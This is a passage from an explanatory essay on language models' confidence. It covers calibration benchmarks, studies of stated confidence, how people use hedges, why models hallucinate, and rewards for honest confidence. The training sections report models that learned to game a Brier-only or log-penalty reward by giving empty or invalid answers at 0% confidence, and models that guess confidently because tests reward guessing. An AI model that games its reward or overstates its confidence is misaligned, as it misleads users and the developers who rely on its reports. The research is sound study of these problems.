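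Nobody has said how consistent a model's probabilities must be to count as credences, and none of these experiments gave people the same tests. Comparing models with people fairly is also difficult. A person who says that a claim is 70% likely usually remembers this when asked about its denial a minute later, and she can adjust her second answer to fit. Researchers generally ask a model the two questions in separate conversations, so it has no memory of the first. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask people the second question after they had forgotten the first, and people would probably answer less consistently than they do now.

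A model's probabilities look less like credences if they change a lot when a question is reworded than if they sum to slightly more or less than 1. If someone gives a claim 0.6 and its denial 0.5, we can still say that her credence in the claim is about 0.6 or a little lower. But if her confidence ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on how we phrased the question, we could not attribute any single number to her. People are sensitive to wording too, but they can often recognise that two questions are the same and settle on one answer.

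### What follows on each view

On the choice-based view, Freedman and Toni's results show that models report probabilities badly, but not what their credences are. The results would be evidence against a model having credences only if it also made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain. Yamin's tests support the view that models have credences, but they cover only simple decisions. A model whose choices depend heavily on the character it plays may also have no credences apart from that character's.

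If a credence is an inner state, incoherent answers are even weaker evidence against a model having credences, because a coherent state could produce them if it were poorly reported. Calibrated answers don't settle the matter either, as the almanac example shows. Only a representation that met Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions would come close to settling it, and the early probes failed the second condition on negated sentences. On this view, Keeling and Street's verdict of plausible but unproven still seems right.

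Stated percentages matter most if, as Lennertz holds, a credence is a thought about how probable something is. On this view, a model that gives nearly 100% to each of six rival answers either has inconsistent thoughts about their probabilities or produces the percentages without having such thoughts. The second seems more likely when the model gives about the same percentage whichever answer it is asked about.

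People who only want useful numbers can leave the philosophical question open, but incoherence still matters when a decision depends on several probabilities. If a model assigns 95% to each of six mutually exclusive diagnoses, a clinic that treats every diagnosis above 90% will treat the patient for six diseases when he can have at most one.

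## How models state their confidence and how readers take it

A patient who asks a chatbot whether his cough is pneumonia sees a single reply, without token probabilities or other sampled answers. The obvious way to judge how far to trust it is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers often have to do the same, because many companies do not release their models' token probabilities.

### Asking a model how sure it is

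A model produces a stated confidence in the same way as any other text. When it writes "90%", it may have given that number a probability of 0.5, "95%" a probability of 0.3 and "80%" a probability of 0.2. The 90% is meant as the chance that the answer is right, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are only the chances that the model would write each number.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number from 0 to 100. A tester can also offer a list of labels. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each label covered a tenth of the scale and counted as the midpoint of that range, so "Highly likely" meant 85%. Labels can help when a model's numbers bunch together. When Google's Gemma 4 was asked for a number, it gave 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions, which made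 the number useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

In ordinary conversation, models mostly express doubt in loose phrases such as "I think" or "probably". These are easy to read but hard to score, because people disagree about what they mean. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, approved a report describing a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". He meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

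Testers also have to decide whether to ask for the model's confidence in the same reply as the answer or in a separate exchange, where they show the model its answer and ask how likely it is to be right. A separate exchange keeps the request for a rating from affecting the answer. However, a model that reasoned for several pages may then have to rate its answer without seeing that reasoning, so Kumaran showed such models their earlier reasoning as well.

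Three papers tested how well models' stated confidence was calibrated, all using models that are now obsolete. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a confidence such as "61%", and the ratings stayed reasonably calibrated on kinds of problems it had not been trained on. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that assistants such as ChatGPT could do this without special training. Their stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, which would make sense if post-training had made those probabilities less accurate. But Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models were usually overconfident, and that most of their ratings were multiples of five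 between 80% and 100%.

### Stated confidence on very hard questions

The most widely used recent figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, explain that models had come to score above 90% on older tests, so those tests could no longer measure the best models. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, each model gives an answer and a confidence in the same reply. Scale then computes a calibration error that squares the gaps before averaging them:

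error = √[ Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² ]

As before, n_b is the number of answers in group b. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. It also means that the error can never be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives the highest average confidence the model can have had. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* names some of the models behind Scale's figures for 1 May 2026:

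| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% |

When the benchmark came out in early 2025, Scale Labs measured accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% right with an error of 39. The lower error doesn't necessarily show that models have become better at judging their own answers. A model that claimed 94% confidence in every answer would have an error of 89 if it got 5% right, and an error of 39 if it got 55% right. Its error would fall by 50 points because it had learned more science, even though its stated confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second most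 accurate model was better calibrated. It got 46.5% right with an error of only 20, so its average confidence cannot have been above 67%.

Like the forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain, a model can have a calibration error near zero even when its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the more extreme examples of a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence, which has no calibration error, and one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence, which has the largest possible error.

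The choice of questions also exaggerates overconfidence. Scale accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it or, if it was multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Human quiz-takers look overconfident for a similar reason when the quiz-writer picks questions with surprising answers. This bias should be strongest for the models that existed when the exam was written, which may partly explain why newer ones look better. A model that is rightly sure of its answer also counts as overconfident when the answer key is wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the key's answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

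### Declining to answer

A model can also show its confidence by saying "I don't know". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to models without letting them search for the answers. They told each model to answer only if it was confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong. Their main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to get right:

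hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not answered)

When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. By the spring of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard had GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Because the score is a simple difference, it is possible to work out the figures that the sources leave out:

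| Model | Right | Wrong | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |

Between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1, the top Claude score rose by 38 points, about 31 from more right answers and only 7 from fewer wrong ones. When Fable 5.1 fails to give the right answer, it is more likely than Opus 4.1 to give a wrong one instead of declining. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models have become more reliable mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. These results support that view, though comparing the two models' failures is not quite fair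 to Fable 5.1, because the questions it still misses are presumably harder and may include more on which it has a plausible but mistaken answer.

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer, even if the answers it does give are no more reliable. Haiku's rate is less than a third of GPT-5's, but when the models answered, Haiku was right about 42% of the time and GPT-5 about 44% (ignoring partly right answers). Haiku declined far more often. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, belongs to a model with only about a billion parameters. A model that small can hardly know much, and it must get its low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

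The scoring subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so under the rule for abstaining, a model should answer whenever its credence is above 0.5. An instruction to answer only when confident does not specify this threshold. A model that declined to answer at a credence of 0.7 would score lower on average, but it might be following the instruction more faithfully than one that answered at 0.55. A single score therefore combines how much a model knows, how well it recognises what it knows and how cautious it is.

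### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. He adapted experiments that measure a rat's confidence by how long it waits for a reward. A model can state its confidence in words before it makes a similar choice, so he could compare the two.

In the first phase of the experiment, a model answered a question and, in a separate exchange, rated how likely its answer was to be right. Nothing in this phase mentioned abstaining. In the second phase, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A repeat of the experiment left this warning out.

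Kumaran tested seven models in eight setups. Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-4o answered immediately, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, and one Qwen model was tested both ways. The questions came from four sets, including Humanity's Last Exam. Three of the sets were multiple choice, so for models that answered immediately Kumaran could also read off the probability of the token for the chosen option. He rescaled these probabilities with a temperature fitted on separate questions.

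He then computed two AUROCs for each measure of confidence, one for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and one for how well it separated the answers the model later gave to the user from those it withheld. Subtracting the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for the later choice gives what he calls the decision–truth gap. For the models that answered immediately, on two sets of questions, the results were:

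| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| answer-token | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |
| stated, with labels | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| stated, as a number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |

Kumaran found that stated confidence was poor at predicting which answers were right, but much better at predicting which answers the model would stand by. The gap between the two averaged 0.16 across all 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and rating format. For reasoning models, it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. For answer-token confidence, which he could measure in 23 combinations, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

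A gap like this is not enough to show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness, because any graded estimate will predict a decision based on it better than it predicts the truth. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for half its answers, of which 60% are right, and 0.7 for the rest, of which 40% are right. It then withholds every answer rated 0.7. Its stated confidence predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.60. The gap is 0.40, although the ratings reflect only a rough estimate of whether each answer is right.

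Kumaran therefore tried to remove the part of stated confidence that reflects evidence about the answer. He used answer-token confidence as a stand-in for that evidence because it was the best predictor of correctness he had. For each model and question set, he fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from answer-token confidence, then subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence to get the residual. If the line predicts 0.80 for an answer and the model states 0.95, the residual is +0.15. He then tested what these residuals predicted.

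In all eight cases with the labelled scale, the residuals still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64). They did not predict correctness (median 0.49), and in several cases answers with lower residuals were right more often. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from answer-token confidence, what remained predicted both correctness (0.69) and the later choice to answer or withhold (0.63). He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

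This argument depends on answer-token confidence capturing nearly all the evidence that stated confidence contains. If it missed some, the residuals would still contain that evidence and could predict the choice simply because the model withholds doubtful answers. Kumaran replies that the residuals would then also predict correctness, which they generally did not. This is a good reply for models that answer immediately, but answer-token confidence is a much weaker stand-in for the evidence in reasoning models, because their reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time they name an option. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer-token confidence in four of the seven cases where Kumaran had both.

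A different assumption seems more doubtful. Kumaran expects that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residuals would be random and would not predict the model's choices. That is right if the noise enters only when the model writes down its rating. But the model could also misjudge an answer, and that misjudgment could affect both its rating and its choice. A doctor who gives too much weight to a patient's cough will overestimate the probability of pneumonia and prescribe antibiotics too readily. Her excess confidence predicts the prescription and is unrelated to whether the patient has pneumonia, but it is still part of her credence. Kumaran grants that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and says his claim is only about what stated confidence follows most closely.

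The distinction matters little to someone who wants to know if an answer is right, because stated confidence is a weak guide either way, but it matters more to whether models have credences. If a credence is whatever guides a person's choices, Kumaran's results make stated confidence look more like a credence than answer-token confidence does, because stated confidence predicts the model's choices better than we would expect from how well it predicts whether answers are right.

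Kumaran also applied linear probes to Gemma 4's activations at the token immediately after its answer. They predicted whether the model would later choose to answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, although it had not yet seen any mention of withholding answers. They predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. A probe on the last token of the question reached 0.68 for the choice, so most of this information appears once the model has answered. The directions in the activations that best predicted the choice and correctness were almost exactly at right angles, so moving along one changes almost nothing along the other. Altering the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

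### Forecasts

In forecasting, the stated probability is the answer, so there is no separate confidence to ask for. If the event has not happened yet, its outcome cannot be in the model's training data.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives models and people the same unresolved questions and compares their Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty. In October 2025, superforecasters led with 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The leading models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if progress continued linearly. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 tournament, ahead of several hundred people. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

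These scores look far better than the calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, but the tasks are very different. Forecasting questions, unlike the exam's, aren't chosen because models fail them, and many have useful base rates, such as how often a share price has risen in the past. A forecaster who starts from such rates and adjusts cautiously will get a respectable Brier score. An obscure exam question about bird anatomy gives a model little to base its confidence on except how hard the question looks.

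### How people use someone else's confidence

Accurate confidence is useful only to a reader who interprets it correctly. People have long misinterpreted each other's confidence too. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people judge which of two brief displays contained a slightly stronger pattern. Each person decided alone, and if they disagreed, they talked it over and made a joint decision. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than either member did alone. When one person saw much worse than the other, the pair did worse than its better member did alone.

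Their explanation is that people tell each other how strong their impression is compared with their own visual noise. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities (how well each separates the displays), adding up impressions of this kind gives a pair the sensitivity

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The best possible combination would give more weight to the person with better eyesight, and its sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²). With the better person's sensitivity set at 1, the two formulas compare like this:

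| Partner's sensitivity | Pair that shares confidence | Best possible pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

A partner improves a joint decision only if his sensitivity is more than about 41% of the better person's. Below that, the pair gives his "pretty sure" the same weight as hers, although he is right much less often when he says it. Xue and colleagues' experiments on easy and hard trials suggest why, since people in them also based their confidence more on the strength of their evidence than on the odds of being right. A reader who gives a model's "90%" the same weight on every subject makes a similar mistake, because answers the model gives with 90% confidence may be right 90% of the time on school geography and 50% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam.

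Readers of ordinary chatbot answers tend to trust them too much. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt or certainty in line with the model's internal confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

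The exact wording of a hedge seems to matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This may be because readers take an impersonal hedge to be about medicine in general and a first-person one to be about the particular answer.

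Hedges only help if the model uses them in the right places. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that models seldom expressed uncertainty on their own. When asked to express their confidence, they claimed to be certain too often, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. People also relied heavily on answers with no marker of confidence, so a wrong answer can mislead them even when the model doesn't claim to be certain.

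### Expressing doubt instead of withholding answers

A model that cannot sharply separate its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold many right answers to avoid a few errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it would still have to withhold about 28%. The share of right answers withheld falls below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

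They therefore propose that a model should give answers it is unsure of and say that it is unsure. They count an error as a hallucination only if the model states it with confidence, so "it may have been 1958, but I'm not certain" is an acceptable guess even if the year is wrong. They call the goal "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the confidence a model expresses in words should match its internal confidence in that answer. In practice, a model should say "I'm sure" if it would give the same answer when asked again, and "I'm not sure" if it might well give a different one. A model that named Canberra in 56 of 100 attempts should say that the capital is *probably* Canberra.

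Stated confidence is faithful when it matches how consistently the model would give the same answer, so a developer can check it without knowing the correct answer. This standard also rules out a model that hedges everything. A model that is right 60% of the time and labels every answer "60% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but it is unfaithful if it would repeat some answers every time and change others at random.

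Yona and colleagues argue that a model can express doubt without tiring readers who like decisive answers, because it can hedge only the date or line of code it is unsure of. They acknowledge the more serious difficulty that a model might learn to imitate this behaviour, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure. It would then often sound appropriately unsure even though its words didn't depend on its internal confidence.

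Faithfulness also guarantees less than readers are likely to assume. A reader who sees "I'm sure" wants to know that the answer is right, but a faithful "I'm sure" means only that the model would give the same answer again. In a well-calibrated base model, how often the model repeats an answer roughly matches how likely the answer is to be right. But a post-trained model may almost always repeat an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right. Its "I'm sure" would be faithful, yet readers who trusted it would be wrong in two cases out of five. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to remove them, although better-calibrated probabilities would let the model warn its readers.

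Kumaran's results also raise the question of which internal state a faithful model should express. In the models he tested, answer-token confidence and stated confidence often disagreed. A model that states high confidence because it is ready to commit to its answer is reporting an internal state accurately, but a patient who wants to know whether he has pneumonia needs it to report a different one.

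## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but the usual training doesn't do this by itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues, gives two reasons why models state falsehoods confidently. Learning to imitate text makes some errors nearly unavoidable, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing.

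### Why base models make things up

Kalai and his colleagues asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that a base model would make such mistakes even if its training text contained no errors.

Suppose a model's training text gives many people's birthdays, always correctly, and rarely includes the phrase "I don't know". The model can't use this text to work out the birthday of someone who isn't mentioned in it. If the model imitates the text well, it will still produce a date, which will be wrong 364 times in 365.

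Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often new data will contain something not seen before. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many others she hasn't seen at all. Similarly, if the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 people's birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further mentions will be of birthdays that aren't in the text. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, if people come up in the questions as often as in the text.

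The general argument compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the text and half random errors. Any language model can sort this pile, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V| / |E| − δ

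Here |V| is the number of valid responses, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses above the cut-off and how often those responses occur in the text. If the text never mentions a person, sorting valid responses from wrong ones is no better than tossing a coin, so the first term is 1. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the error rate is at least 0.99 − δ.

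A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be very large because that answer is rare in the training text. Next-token training keeps δ small, for much the same reason that it tends to produce semantic calibration. So when Kalai and colleagues write that a model without errors cannot be calibrated, they mean it cannot match its training text. An assistant that declines half of all questions imitates that text badly, but its stated confidence could still match its accuracy exactly. They also say that errors are inevitable only for base models, since a program that used a list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up.

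### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know," but most benchmarks give it no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

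In a post about the paper, OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models from 2025 and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns show how many points each model would have scored per 100 questions, with and without a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
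| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points, although it made nearly three times as many errors. (With the penalty, even the more careful model would have done slightly better by declining every question.)

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t), so answering would raise a model's expected score only if its chance of being right was above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. They want to add these instructions to tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would be easy to ignore.

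Stating the threshold matters because a single model can then do best at every threshold by becoming more cautious as it rises. If testers keep the threshold secret, the result depends partly on whether a model's usual caution happens to suit it. Testers could also repeat the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model's errors fall as they should, which would test its confidence without asking it for a number.

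Developers can penalise wrong answers in post-training whatever the leaderboards measure, and OpenAI's comparison of two models suggests that this reduces accuracy only slightly. GPT-5-thinking-mini's accuracy was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its error rate was 49 points lower. The pressure from leaderboards is probably real, but it cannot fully explain models' wrong answers if developers can avoid so many of them with so little loss of accuracy.

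A stated penalty also helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. And a model might learn to be careful only when the instructions mention a penalty, but users' questions almost never mention one.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" treats a date that is off by a day the same as one that is off by a century, and ignores hedges and requests for clarification. They also note that giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

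### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with an automatic check that gives 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model worked out, and its stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and used this reward instead:

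reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score. A right answer earns 0.99 at a stated confidence of 90% and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the point for correctness is worth p on average, and the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast. The expected reward is therefore

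p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Because the Brier score is proper, the model gets the highest average reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p, the chance that its answer is right. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest reports, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. If the model picks the better answer but reports 90% confidence, its average reward falls to 0.36 − (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.27.

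The point for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum reward of 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. An honest report on an answer with probability p of being right earns less, −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 when p is 60%. Damani and colleagues tried the Brier penalty alone on a model that had already learned to answer well, and its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated.

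A log penalty can cause the same problem even with the point for correctness. An honest report then earns p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is often negative:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores higher on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving more weight to correctness shrinks this range but never removes it, because the log penalty has no upper limit. Even with five points for a right answer, the wrong answer would score higher on average than an attempt with less than about a 2% chance. The guarantee extends to other proper scores with bounded penalties if the reward for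 correctness is large enough.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, or it could give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier penalty made real predictions and got 34.4% right, with a calibration error of 0.02. The model trained with the log penalty learned to give the invalid answer almost every time. On ordinary questions, the log penalty did not have this effect and did only slightly worse than the Brier penalty. The model may have been right often enough on those questions for real attempts to earn more reward, or it may never have found the strategy of giving invalid answers.

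### What the reward achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. The researchers then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

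| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| the same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

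The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error equal to its error rate on HotpotQA and the other datasets, as it would if it reported 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one point.

That comparison favours the new reward, because the other model was not trained to state its confidence. A fairer comparison is with the classifier, a second copy of the 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The classifier came close to the new method on HotpotQA but did worse on the other datasets.

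After training on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, the model had a calibration error on mathematics of 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with the new one, and its accuracy was about 73% with both. But the classifier had the same calibration error as the new method and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A model trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before the new method was applied also reached 0.78. However, its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, largely because it often put random numbers in the answer space. A one-line instruction not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

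Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the new reward, and a smaller part comes from having the model analyse its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-trained model for this analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained with the new reward to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Results for other models were more mixed. With OLMo 2, another 7-billion-parameter model, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.38. With the newer Qwen3-8B it was 0.23 instead of 0.36, which is still large given that the model had trained on this kind of question.

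The main weakness is that the model's calibration transfers poorly to unfamiliar questions. On these, its stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.21), seven times as much as on HotpotQA. Its confidence in rival answers to the same question added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, as the laws of probability require, but often to more than 1 on other questions.

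### What models learn about their own accuracy

A model could learn to predict its accuracy from an internal sign of doubt that works for any question, or from experience of which kinds of question it usually gets right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports evidence of both.

Researchers trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic, before answering them and without any written reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. The training adjusted LoRA adapters and a linear probe to reduce the squared error of the prediction. The confidence was therefore a number read from the network's activations rather than stated in words. The researchers held out whole topics for testing.

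Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73. Some of this increase may come from using a probe instead of a stated number. There was no exact baseline for the probe, because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers.

Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or only consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not it is the right one:

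consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, and M is the number of options. With four options, the two measures can come apart completely:

| Probabilities for the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 for the right one, 0.01 for each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 for a wrong one, 0.01 for each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 for the right one, 0.5 for a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.50 |

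On medical topics outside the training data, such as eye and skin diseases, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of a blind guess being right, even though its accuracy was close to zero on many questions because it firmly preferred a wrong option. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

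The held-out arithmetic test, on easy multiplication, was much closer to its training data, which included easy addition and harder multiplication. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions about science or medicine, the models' confidence followed the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence came to consistency.

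On science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency early in training. Later it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on new topics. Moving the probe to the middle of the network largely removed its ability to track accuracy in arithmetic but left its link with consistency intact. The probe was therefore not just copying the answer probabilities that the network computes at its end.

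A doctor might likewise lower her confidence about rashes after learning that she often misdiagnoses them. A colleague could learn the same thing from her record, and neither of them could infer much from it about how well she diagnoses coughs. Without such a record, she can only go by how strongly the evidence seems to favour one diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can seem as clear to her as a correct one.

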